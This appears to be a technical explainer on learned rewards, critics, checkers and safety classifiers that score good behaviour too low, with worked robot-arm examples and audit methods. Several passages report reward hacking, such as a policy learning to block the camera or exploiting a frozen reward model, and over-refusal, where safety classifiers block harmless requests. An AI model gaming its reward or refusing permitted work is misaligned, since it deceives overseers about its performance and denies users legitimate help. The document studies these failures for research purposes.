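# Reward underestimation: when learned rewards, critics and safety filters score good behaviour too low

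## What it means for a learned objective to score too low

Reward underestimation occurs when a score that developers use to train or filter an AI system is too low for good behaviour. Nobody can judge every movement a robot makes or every answer a language model writes, so developers build a stand-in for that judgement, such as a model trained on human ratings, a program that marks answers right or wrong, or a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. The term *learned objective* covers any such score, including one from a checking program that involves no learning.

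When a learned objective scores good behaviour too low, a system in training may never learn that behaviour, or a filter may discard it. The opposite error is to score bad behaviour too high, in which case the system may learn to produce it. Researchers call this reward hacking or exploitation.

### The components, on a robot arm

A robot arm that must lift an object off a table can illustrate all the components.

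The *policy* is the system in training, seen as a rule that maps situations to actions. The arm's policy maps camera images and joint angles to motor commands, and a language model's policy maps a prompt to an answer.

The *reward* is a numerical score for what the policy has just done. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a function R(x, u) of the environment's state x and the policy's action u. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it collects more reward over time. In a simulator, the designer can compute the reward exactly. For example, in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) had a simulated arm pick up a banana-shaped object, and based the reward on the gripper's distance from the object and the object's height above its tray.

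A camera over a real table does not provide those two quantities, so designers often train a *learned reward*, a model that predicts the reward from examples. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and gives each frame a progress score between 0 and 1.

A *critic* is a learned estimate of the total future reward that follows an action, written as Q in papers. When the open gripper sits just above the object, the immediate reward is modest, but a good critic gives "close the gripper" a high value because the lift comes next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives confusing reward with value as the first in a list of practical pitfalls. The distinction matters here because a critic's estimate can be too low even when every reward is correct.

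A *discriminator* is a classifier trained to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the policy's. Adversarial imitation learning uses its output as the reward. An expert demonstrates the lift several times, and the arm receives a higher reward the more closely its attempts resemble the demonstrations.

A *checker*, which most papers call a verifier, is a program or model that marks a result right or wrong. For the arm, it could be a script that tests whether the object is above a set height at the end of each attempt. For a language model, it compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against tests.

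A *safety classifier* is a separate model that screens requests or outputs and blocks the ones it labels harmful. On the arm, it might halt any motion likely to strike a person. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a language model system that passes biology requests to a less capable model when the classifier flags them. A classifier's mistakes affect users directly, without first passing through training.

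### The sign of the error

Write r\*(x) for the score that behaviour x deserves by the designer's standard, and r̂(x) for the score that the learned objective gives. The error is the difference:

error(x) = r̂(x) − r\*(x)

A negative error is underestimation and a positive error is overestimation. Suppose the true reward r\* is 1 for a successful lift and 0 for a failed one. If an arm lifts the object cleanly and the learned reward is 0.3, the error is −0.7. Xu and Denil's arm shows the opposite error, because the learned reward stayed high when the arm dropped the object with the gripper outside the camera's view. For a critic, the true expected total of future reward takes the place of r\*.

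The subtraction depends on a choice of r\* and requires both scores to share a scale. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) define r\* as the reward the designer intends. They point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as good under one intention and bad under another. The same is true of a lift that dents the object. The shared scale is a problem because many reward models learn only from comparisons, such as "attempt A was better than attempt B". Liang and colleagues note that comparisons fix a reward only up to a monotone transformation, meaning any rescaling that preserves the order. Such a model has no natural zero, so calling its scores "too low" is meaningless until someone anchors the scale, for instance by requiring that a completed task score 1.

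### False rejection and false acceptance

Checkers and safety classifiers label behaviour as good or bad, and many learned rewards do too once a designer sets a threshold. A *false rejection* is good behaviour marked bad, and a *false acceptance* is bad behaviour marked good. The threshold determines how much underestimation causes a rejection. In their training runs, Liang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success when its predicted probability of success exceeded 0.6, but in a separate test of failure detection they used 0.5. If the same model scores a clean lift at 0.55, the lift fails under the first threshold and passes under the second.

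The two error rates have different denominators:

false rejection rate = P(rejected | good) = good behaviour rejected ÷ all good behaviour

false acceptance rate = P(accepted | bad) = bad behaviour accepted ÷ all bad behaviour

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts at the lift succeed, and a checker rejects 30 of the successes and 880 of the 900 failures. Its false rejection rate is 30%, and its false acceptance rate is 20 in 900, about 2%. Yet its verdicts are right 95% of the time, and only 30 of the 910 rejected attempts, about 3%, were good. Somebody who looks only at the rejects or the overall accuracy will therefore think the checker is sound. The false rejection rate can't be calculated from a test set with no good behaviour in it, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of flaws in checkers, reports "N/A" in that case rather than zero.

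Robot reward models differ widely in their false rejection and false acceptance rates. Liang and colleagues tested several as failure detectors on seven robot-arm tasks. VLAC, an earlier reward model, caught 95% of the failed attempts but recognised only 10% of the successful ones, a false rejection rate of 90%. On five of the seven tasks, it recognised no successes. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, recognised every success but caught only 20% of the failures, a false acceptance rate of 80%.

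Both kinds of error can also corrupt training data. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) considers robots that learn by imitating recorded attempts, where an automatic check labels each recording a success or a failure. A false acceptance adds a failed attempt to the examples the robot imitates, while a false rejection causes a pipeline that keeps only successes to discard a good attempt.

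### One error, two opposite names

Most papers call these errors "false positives" or "false negatives", but the two terms swap meanings between fields because a positive is whatever the classifier is meant to detect. Checkers are meant to detect correct answers, so Gupta and Joshi call a rejected correct answer a false negative. Harm classifiers are meant to detect harm, so in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 safety classifiers, a high false positive rate means that a classifier refuses too much safe content.

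The clash also occurs within a single field, and even within a single paper. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, train a safety classifier and call harmless samples positive and harmful ones negative, the reverse of the usual convention. Liang and colleagues count 45 false positives for a rival model, RoboReward, meaning failed attempts that it scored as successes. They later fault VLAC for "many false positives on successful executions", where the mistake is the opposite one of scoring successes as failures.

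| What the classifier looks for | Example | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Gupta and Joshi | false negative | false positive |
| Harmful content | *TRACE* | false positive | false negative |
| Successful robot attempts | Liang and colleagues, on RoboReward | false negative | false positive |
| Failed robot attempts | Liang and colleagues, on VLAC | false positive | false negative |

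Anyone comparing published rates should therefore first find out which class the paper treats as positive.

### Three shapes of underestimation

Two learned objectives can be too low by the same average amount and do quite different damage, because the shortfall can take different shapes.

In a *uniform shift*, every score drops by the same amount c, so r̂ = r\* − c. The differences between scores stay the same, so training that depends only on comparisons is unaffected. For example, Gupta and Joshi describe a common method for language models that subtracts the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, which cancels c. The shift matters when attempts can differ in length, because an attempt of T steps loses cT in total. Suppose the arm should earn 0.2 per step while it approaches the object, and a shift of 1 turns that into −0.8. Fifty steps of approach then total −40, while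 triggering the emergency stop on the first step totals −0.8. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias, where rewards that are always negative favour ending the attempt early and rewards that are always positive favour prolonging it.

In a *squeeze*, scores bunch together near the bottom of the scale, roughly r̂ = a·r\* with a small positive a. Good behaviour may still score higher than bad, but only slightly. Discriminators are prone to this. In the version that Xu and Denil describe, the discriminator gives a probability D that a state came from the expert, and the reward is −log(1 − D). If the discriminator can distinguish the policy's attempts by an irrelevant cue, such as the lighting, D stays near zero whatever the robot arm does. A clean lift with D = 0.02 then gets a reward of about 0.02 and a fumble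 with D = 0.01 gets about 0.01, whereas a lift classified as the expert's with D = 0.9 would get about 2.3.

Random false rejections also narrow the gap between the average rewards for good and bad behaviour. If a checker's mistakes depend only on whether the behaviour is good or bad, a good attempt earns on average 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a bad one earns the false acceptance rate. The gap therefore shrinks from 1 to 1 minus the sum of the two rates, known as Youden's index.

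In a *local dip*, the scores are right almost everywhere but too low for one kind of good behaviour. A reward learned only from lifts from above may give a low score to an equally good lift from the side. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found local dips in mathematics checkers, one of which accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. Safety classifiers have local dips for harmless requests that contain alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a computer process. An average easily hides a dip if the affected behaviour is rare in the test data, and it can hide overestimation in the same way. Lukas, a co-author of a 2025 conference paper on reward learning, describes reward models that are accurate on their training data but give a high score to some rare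 style of harmful answer.

Telling the shapes apart takes more than one measurement. *Dream2Reward* (2026), which proposes a reward model for robots, measures both AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, and the gap between the scores of successes and failures. A uniform shift changes neither, provided the attempts are equally long. A squeeze that preserves the order shrinks the raw gap but doesn't change AUC. However, *Dream2Reward* rescales each model's scores to a common range before comparing gaps, and such rescaling would also hide a squeeze that affects all scores equally. A local dip lowers AUC for the affected kind of behaviour but may barely change the overall AUC.

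### Where the idea comes from, and its other names

In 2019, Xu and Denil treated reward "under- and over-estimation" as a single problem with a common remedy. They observed that rewards learned from rated examples tend to be too high in situations the ratings do not cover, while discriminators tend to end up giving low reward to everything.

Later work mostly studies underestimation under other names. In offline reinforcement learning, which trains critics on a fixed log of past experience, researchers call it over-conservatism or, as in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "over-pessimistic value estimation". The usual term in imitation learning is discriminator overfitting, and in work on answer checkers it is verifier false negatives. Safety researchers call it over-refusal, which Li and Zhan define as blocking harmless outputs. Gupta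 and Joshi complain that even the literature on checker errors is spread over communities that rarely cite one another. These errors all make scores too low, but they need different remedies, since the fix for a discriminator that compresses every score won't fix a checker that rejects correct answers because of a full stop.

### Low by accident and low on purpose

Some scores are too low because a designer wanted them so. The clearest case is the critic in offline reinforcement learning, which cannot try an uncertain action to see what happens. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the standard precaution, known as *pessimism*:

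Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + P̂V̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

The first term is the estimated reward for action a in state s, and the second is the estimated value of what follows. The penalty Γ is larger when the log contains fewer similar cases. If the log holds hundreds of lifts from above and three from the side, the critic lowers its score for the side lift, even if that lift is better. The designer accepts this loss to get a policy that does not rely too heavily on a log entry that may look good only by chance.

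The precaution can go too far. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes an appropriate bias, which stops errors from growing, from excessive pessimism, which reverses the true order of two actions. Suppose the top lift is worth 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and the side lift is worth 6 with an uncertainty of 3. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 4.5 for the top lift and 3 for the side lift, so the policy picks the top lift even though it is worth less.

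Designers can also lower scores deliberately by a uniform amount. Liang and colleagues added −1 to the reward at every step of a task until the robot succeeded, so that only success could bring a positive reward and delay was always penalised. With safety classifiers, designers can set the boundary so that the classifier blocks more requests. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and describes a safety margin of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless.

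These deliberate penalties are all underestimates by the definition above, and they affect the policy or the user in the same way as accidental ones. But the designer knows how large a deliberate penalty is and why it exists, and can reduce it when the reason weakens. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to draw finer distinctions, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Accidental underestimates are harder to correct because someone has to find them first, and there is no explicit penalty to reduce.

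## How scores that are too low change behaviour, and why the error hides itself

The effect of an accidental underestimate on a policy depends on which scores it lowers and by how much. Lowering every score by the same amount can make a robot quit, shrinking the differences between scores slows its learning, and scoring one good behaviour too low steers it towards a substitute. A developer could easily blame any of these effects on a hard task or a weak policy.

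### A uniform shift can make quitting pay

A uniform shift does its damage when the policy can cut short an episode, meaning a single attempt at the task.

Suppose the robot arm truly earns 0.05 for each of the 20 steps that a lift takes, and a further 1 on completion. The lift is worth 20 × 0.05 + 1 = 2.0, and quitting at the start is worth 0. Suppose also that the learned reward is too low by 0.12 at every step. Each step then scores −0.07, so the lift totals 20 × (−0.07) + 1 = −0.4. Quitting still scores 0, so a policy that maximises the learned reward will quit. Quitting scores higher than lifting once the shift exceeds 0.1 per step, the lift's total value divided by its 20 steps. If a task worth 2.0 took 200 steps, a shift of just over 0.01 would be enough.

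The score of zero for quitting matters as much as the shift. If the arm had to stay idle for the remaining steps at −0.12 each, quitting would total −2.4, and the lift would lead by 2.0, its true margin.

Reinforcement learning treats the end of an episode as a move into an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave. Most imitation methods give that state a reward of zero, often without stating it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced early quitting in adversarial imitation to this zero. Whether the resulting termination bias pushes the agent to end episodes early or to prolong them depends on the formula that converts the discriminator's probability D into a reward.

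| Reward formula | Sign of the reward | Effect when ending the episode scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | favours prolonging the episode |
| log D | never positive | favours ending it |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either, but mostly negative early in training | favours ending it at first |

The last formula gives an untrained policy negative rewards, because the discriminator can easily tell it from the expert. The reward is zero when the discriminator can't tell them apart (D = 0.5), but at D = 0.1 it is about −2.2. A policy that receives such rewards at every step does better by ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained this way commonly finish early instead of learning to imitate.

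The formula −log(1 − D) has the opposite fault and can score a detour above the expert's route. The paper illustrates this with two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could step back to the first state once before finishing. Even if the backward step earns nothing, the agent collects the reward for the forward step twice. With the paper's discriminator values and a discount of 1% per step, the detour earns a total of about 2.44, compared with about 1.78 for the expert's route.

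A constant reward can be mistaken for successful imitation. When Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, every action earned the same positive reward. A simulated one-legged robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the longer it stayed upright, the more reward it collected. A developer who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that the discriminator had learned to recognise expert behaviour.

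To fix this, they learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. They add an input that marks whether the episode has ended, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert also reaches that state. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and the usual zero for the absorbing state, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With a learned reward for the absorbing state, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

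### Squeezed scores leave little to learn from

A squeeze that leaves the ranking intact can still cripple training, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed for language models. Their explanation rests on *reward variance*, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for answers that the current policy is likely to give. For two answers y and y′ sampled from the policy for the same prompt,

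Var(r̂) = ½ · E[(r̂(y) − r̂(y′))²]

Accuracy measures only how many pairs the model ranks correctly. If half of the policy's answers score 1 and half score 0, the variance of the scores is 0.25. Lowering the top score from 1 to 0.1 cuts the variance to 0.0025 but doesn't change accuracy.

Training by *policy gradient*, the usual method, makes answers with above-average scores more likely and answers with below-average scores less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on how far the score is from the average, so nearly equal scores produce almost no gradient. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient stays small in a whole region around the starting policy. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. A hundredfold drop in variance therefore raises this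 minimum time by a factor of about 4.6, and the actual delay can be longer.

They also prove that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. A model that gets almost every ranking wrong can train a policy quickly if it scores one good answer far above everything else. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, so the result needed checking on real language models.

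To check this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A separate, high-quality reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They made one of the training rewards by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their ranking.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
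|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Model trained on answers from a standard dataset | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the learned models worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.40 for accuracy. An average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative figure for accuracy shouldn't be generalised. The advantage of the less accurate models was also temporary. In longer runs with them, the true reward levelled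 off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model might separate excellent answers from good ones, yet give the same low score to everything a weaker policy produces. In the extreme case, a checker rejects every answer in a group, so the policy has no differences in reward to learn from.

If the differences between scores all shrank tenfold, multiplying every score by ten would restore them exactly. But training estimates the gradient from a limited sample of answers, and when the true gradient is tiny, noise can dominate the estimate. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying the scores amplifies this noise too, and rescaling did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments. They suggest training reward models to leave a larger margin between good and bad answers, or sampling more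 answers per prompt.

Squeezing scores together does no harm in *best-of-N sampling*, where a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because only the order of the scores matters. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. A developer can therefore find that the same model works well for choosing among answers but badly as a training reward.

### A local dip redirects the policy

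If a learned reward scores a robot arm's side lifts too low, but scores other lifts correctly, the arm learns to lift from above. Its reward rises during training and its lifts succeed, so nothing looks wrong. Performance suffers only where lifting from above works worse than lifting from the side, for example when a shelf blocks the gripper from above.

The policy can also replace good behaviour with behaviour that the reward overestimates. Suppose every genuine lift should score 1 but scores 0.4, and blocking the camera should score 0 but scores 0.5. The policy learns to block the camera. If genuine lifts had scored 1, it would have learned to lift, even with blocking the camera still scored at 0.5. Raising the score of good behaviour can therefore prevent some exploitation without correcting the overestimate.

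A common cause of dips in critics' scores is a correction for noise. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning* (Turcato, Sinigaglia and colleagues, 2024) studies a widely used method that trains two critics and takes the lower of their estimates. Suppose an action is worth 1, and each critic is independently 3 too high or 3 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is then −2 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, which averages −0.5, so a safe action worth 0 looks better.

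Turcato and colleagues built a small test of this kind. The agent could end the episode with a reward of 0 or take a branch whose reward varied between −4 and 6, averaging 1. An agent that used the lower estimate struggled to learn to take the branch, while one that used the higher estimate learned faster. When the researchers changed the average to −1, the agent with the higher estimate struggled most. Among the standard simulated robot tasks they report, the lower estimate gave the best results on four, including a walking humanoid, and the worst on two others, where the higher estimate did best.

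A rare dip is hard to detect from the average error. Side lifts that make up 1% of the test data and score 0.8 too low add only 0.008 to it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that a sufficiently small average error guarantees low *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. But for any fixed average error, there are realistic data distributions in which the trained policy can still have high regret. The paper is mainly about overestimates, in the form of loopholes that a policy finds during training.

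### Why a learner corrects one error and keeps the other

A learner that gathers its own data avoids behaviour it underestimates, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. It does discover its overestimates, because it tries the behaviour it scores too high.

Suppose a learner has correctly estimated option A's value at 0.5. Option B succeeds 70% of the time and is worth 0.7, but only four of the learner's first ten tries at B succeeded, so it estimates B at 0.4. Luck at least this bad occurs about one time in twenty. If the learner always takes the option with the higher estimate, it never tries B again, so its estimate for B stays at 0.4. It loses 0.2 per choice on average, or about 200 over the next 1,000 choices.

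Overestimating an option loses far less reward. Suppose B is worth only 0.3, but six of the first ten tries succeeded. This is exactly as likely as four successes for an option worth 0.7. The estimate of 0.6 makes the learner choose B again, and after about five more tries at B's true success rate, the estimate falls to 0.5. The total loss is about 1 unit of reward. Five more tries would typically have raised the underestimated option's estimate to 0.5 as well, but the low estimate keeps the learner from making them.

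Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect*, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too. They were explaining why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. Learning that repeats whatever has succeeded is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. Slower or less precise learning reduces this bias because the learner gives up less readily, but the learner also persists longer with options that really are poor.

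A learner can underestimate an option even if it never stops sampling it entirely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that takes two samples of an option whose true value is zero, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 on average, because the ten new samples dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. If single samples have a standard deviation of 1, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative. The bias grows in proportion to that standard deviation, which fits the finding that risky options are underestimated most.

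More careful statistics do not remove the effect completely. Denrell also analyses Bayesian learners, who start from correct prior beliefs and give small samples less weight. Their errors average out to zero across all learners, but under normal distributions most of them end up with a belief below the average true value, and a minority with higher beliefs balances them. The direction of the bias depends on the sampling rule. A learner that takes more samples after a bad start than after a good one overestimates on average.

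Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version for choices among many options. They assume that a better record for an option never makes the learner less likely to choose it, and that the record of an option the learner passes over doesn't affect its choice among the rest. The average of an option's observed results is then, in expectation, never above its true value, and is strictly below it whenever the results affect how often the learner tries the option.

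The bias appears almost immediately. Suppose a learner tries two options once each, one with a 0.7 chance of success and the other with a 0.5 chance. It then retries the one that did better, choosing the 0.7 option if they tie. By the formulas of Nie and colleagues, the estimates after these three tries average about 0.65 and 0.46, both below the true values.

How long the bias lasts depends on how the learner explores. In simulations with two or five options, Nie and colleagues found that a rule that always chose the option with the highest average produced estimates about 0.2 too low after 1,000 rounds. A rule that chose at random 10% of the time had almost no bias in long runs. With a rule that gives rarely tried options a bonus, the bias for the best option soon vanished, but inferior options could remain underestimated.

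The same asymmetry affects the people who maintain a learned objective, because they usually inspect what the policy produces. When a behaviour is scored too high, the policy produces it often, so reviewers see it and can correct the score. If the score is too low, the policy stops producing the behaviour, and reviewers have no examples that would reveal the error.

### Rejections that leave no outcome

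A filter can hide its false rejections even if it never learns from its results. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail decisions. Records show whether a released defendant returned to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. The recorded outcomes therefore cover only the defendants whom judges chose to release. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which compares judges with an algorithm, has the same gap in its data on crimes committed after release.

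D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender that wanted to test an AI system on past loan applications. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the lender could check repayment records to see who was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, the lender had no repayment record because it never made the loan. The lender sees its false acceptances when borrowers default, but its false rejections mainly hurt the applicants.

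Suppose officers refused 100 applicants whom the system would have approved. Anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid, so the lender's records can only place the system's performance within a range. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial of two live decision processes can narrow this range, because each process approves some applicants whom the other would refuse. Some uncertainty remains because both processes refuse some applicants whom the system would approve, and collecting more records of the same kind would not remove it.

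### On fixed data, the asymmetry reverses

The hot stove effect seems to conflict with another well-known result, the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated.

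The effect can be large. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original paper's figures, which had understated it. In the simulation, a decision-maker picks from three options. If all three have the same true value, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If the true values are 1.0 apart, the excess is still 0.54, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 2.0 apart, the excess is 0.21.

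Both results can hold because they describe different averages. Nie and colleagues point out that the estimate for whichever option currently looks best tends to be too high. But different options look best in different runs, and the average estimate for any particular option across all runs is too low.

A learner can correct an overestimate only if it can try its choice and update the estimate. Suppose the option worth 0.3 is again estimated at 0.6, but the learner has only a fixed log of past attempts and can't update its estimate from new ones. It never discovers the mistake, so it loses 0.2 on each of its next 1,000 choices, or 200 in total, just as it does when it underestimates the option worth 0.7. When it could correct the estimate, it lost only about 1 in total.

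Adding more options then makes overestimation the greater danger. Suppose the log holds ten tries at each of 100 options worth 0.3, alongside the known option worth 0.5. The chance that at least one of the poor options appears to be worth 0.6 or more is over 99%, and the learner will choose it. More options make underestimation through bad luck less of a danger. If the log instead held ten tries at each of ten options worth 0.7, the chance that all ten appeared to be worth 0.4 or less would be negligible, so the learner would almost certainly find a good one. This protection depends on independent errors. If a learned reward scores every side lift too low, the learner will reject all of them, however many kinds the log contains.

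Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which pulls uncertain estimates towards what the decision-maker expected beforehand. Pessimism serves a similar purpose in offline reinforcement learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains the difference between online and offline learning in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represent the situations that matter. An online learner can improve its coverage by exploring, but an offline learner is limited to the data in its log.

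Many language models fall between these cases. The policy generates new answers throughout training, but the reward model that scores them is often frozen. When the policy tries an overestimated answer, it gets another high score instead of a correction, so it learns to exploit the error. Developers can correct the overestimates the policy has found by collecting human ratings of its current answers and retraining the reward model on them. But those ratings won't cover answers the policy stopped giving because they scored too low, unless developers add them from another source.

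## How to test a learned objective for underestimation

Training and filtering both tend to remove the evidence of underestimation, so developers have to look for it deliberately. The six tests below work for any learned objective. Most rely on a *trusted judge*, meaning a better standard than the objective, such as an expert, a slow but exact checker or the real outcome.

### 1. Score examples already known to be good

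A test for underestimation starts with good behaviour that was not used to build the objective, such as successful lifts, expert answers or ordinary harmless requests. Developers can test a discriminator on expert demonstrations held out of training, and a critic by comparing its estimates with the returns that the policy actually collects. They can test a checker by submitting each reference answer as though a model had written it. A checker can reject even these answers, and Xin cites an evaluation program that accepts only about 94% of its own.

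Every item in the set is good, so the share that the objective rejects is the false rejection rate for behaviour of that kind. If it accepts all of 100 independent examples, the true rate is probably below 3%. The test takes little work where good examples already exist, but it can't reveal low scores for good behaviour that doesn't resemble them, such as lifts from the side when the set contains only lifts from above.

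### 2. Judge a random sample of the rejects

The next step is to draw a random sample of the outputs that the objective rejected and have a trusted judge assess them. Suppose a checker accepts 4,000 of a policy's 10,000 answers and rejects the other 6,000. Experts assess 400 randomly chosen rejects and find that 48, or 12%, are good, which implies about 720 good answers among the 6,000 rejects. The experts also sample the accepted answers and find that 95% are good, which implies about 3,800 good answers among the 4,000 accepted.

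| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,800 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Rejected | 720 | 5,280 | 6,000 |
| Total | 4,520 | 5,480 | 10,000 |

false rejection rate = 720 ÷ 4,520 ≈ 16%

With 400 rejects, the 95% confidence interval for the 12% figure runs from about 9% to 15%, which puts the false rejection rate between roughly 12% and 19%. This range treats the 95% figure for accepted answers as exact, but even if that figure came from only 200 answers, its uncertainty would move the result by less than half a percentage point. The same table gives a false acceptance rate of about 4% and a Youden's index of about 0.80.

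The 12% is the share of rejects that are good, so a developer can use it to estimate how much a second look at the rejects would recover. The 16% is the false rejection rate, the share of good answers that the checker rejects, and it measures how much good behaviour goes unrewarded. The two can differ widely. If a weaker policy had produced 9,000 rejects and 1,000 accepted answers, with 12% and 95% of them good as before, the false rejection rate would be 53%. With 1,000 rejects and 9,000 accepted answers, it would be 1.4%.

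Lawyers face the same problem when they search large collections for documents relevant to a case. Lee and Podolny warn that the same low share of relevant documents among those discarded can be fine in one collection but concerning in another where relevant documents are rare.

Sampling only one pile of discards can also mislead. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example with five million documents. Software sets aside four million unread, and human reviewers mark 250,000 of the rest as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant. Sampling only the unread documents gives an estimate that the search found 76% of the relevant ones. Sampling all three piles lowers the estimate to 37%, mainly because the reviewers had marked 300,000 relevant documents as irrelevant. AI pipelines can also have several piles, for example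 if a program drops overlong answers before the checker receives them, so an audit needs a sample from each pile.

ACEDS also warns that reviewers can be biased when they know every document they are reviewing was rejected. Auditors can avoid this by mixing accepted and rejected outputs and hiding the verdicts from them.

The test requires a few hundred expert judgements, and halving the width of the interval takes four times as many. It can easily miss low scores that affect only a rare kind of good answer. If 1% of the good answers used a format that the checker always rejected, only about three of the 400 sampled rejects would be in that format. The sample also leaves out any answers that the policy has stopped producing.

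### 3. Rewrite outputs without changing their meaning

If an objective accepts a good output but rejects a rewrite with the same meaning, the rejection is an error. Nobody has to judge each case, so this test can cover far more cases than an expert could.

Xin used this method in September 2026 to audit four mathematics checkers. The audit applied 43 transformations in 14 categories to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and produced 307,420 verdicts in all. Some transformations preserve the mathematical meaning by construction, such as adding a space or converting a fraction to a decimal. If a checker rejects the result, that is a certified false rejection. Others change the meaning, such as adding one to the answer, so accepting the result is a certified false acceptance. For a third group, such as adding units, the correct verdict depends on what the checker is designed to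 handle, so Xin reported those results without counting them as errors.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that received a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade of text, numerical and symbolic comparisons | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

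Xin scored each checker only on the categories it claims to handle, so each faced between about 23,000 and 31,000 equivalent rewrites. The two settings of the same software library, Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. The cascade was right about every rewrite it could parse, but it failed to parse 12.7% of them. A policy might earn zero whether a checker fails to parse a correct answer or wrongly rejects it, but a developer would have to fix the first problem in the cascade's parser and the second in the other checkers' rules for comparing answers.

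The breakdown by category shows where to start. For Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejections, whereas an earlier explanation had attributed them to the parsing of LaTeX, the notation for typesetting mathematics. But that figure depends heavily on the mix of rewrites in the test. The checker rejected about 37% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and a similar share of rewritten sets, but the test had 15,704 of the former and only 634 of the latter. Xin acknowledges that real outputs don't contain these variants in equal proportions. The audit can therefore locate errors but not predict how often a policy will encounter them.

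The edits that changed the meaning also exposed an overestimate. The cascade tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

When a reward model reads an instruction, developers can test it by rewriting the instruction and leaving the behaviour unchanged. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, did this with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases. Three language models screened each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded it if any model detected a change of meaning. In a check on 210 paraphrases, the screen caught 24 of the 25 that human annotators flagged, and removed another 17 that the annotators had not flagged.

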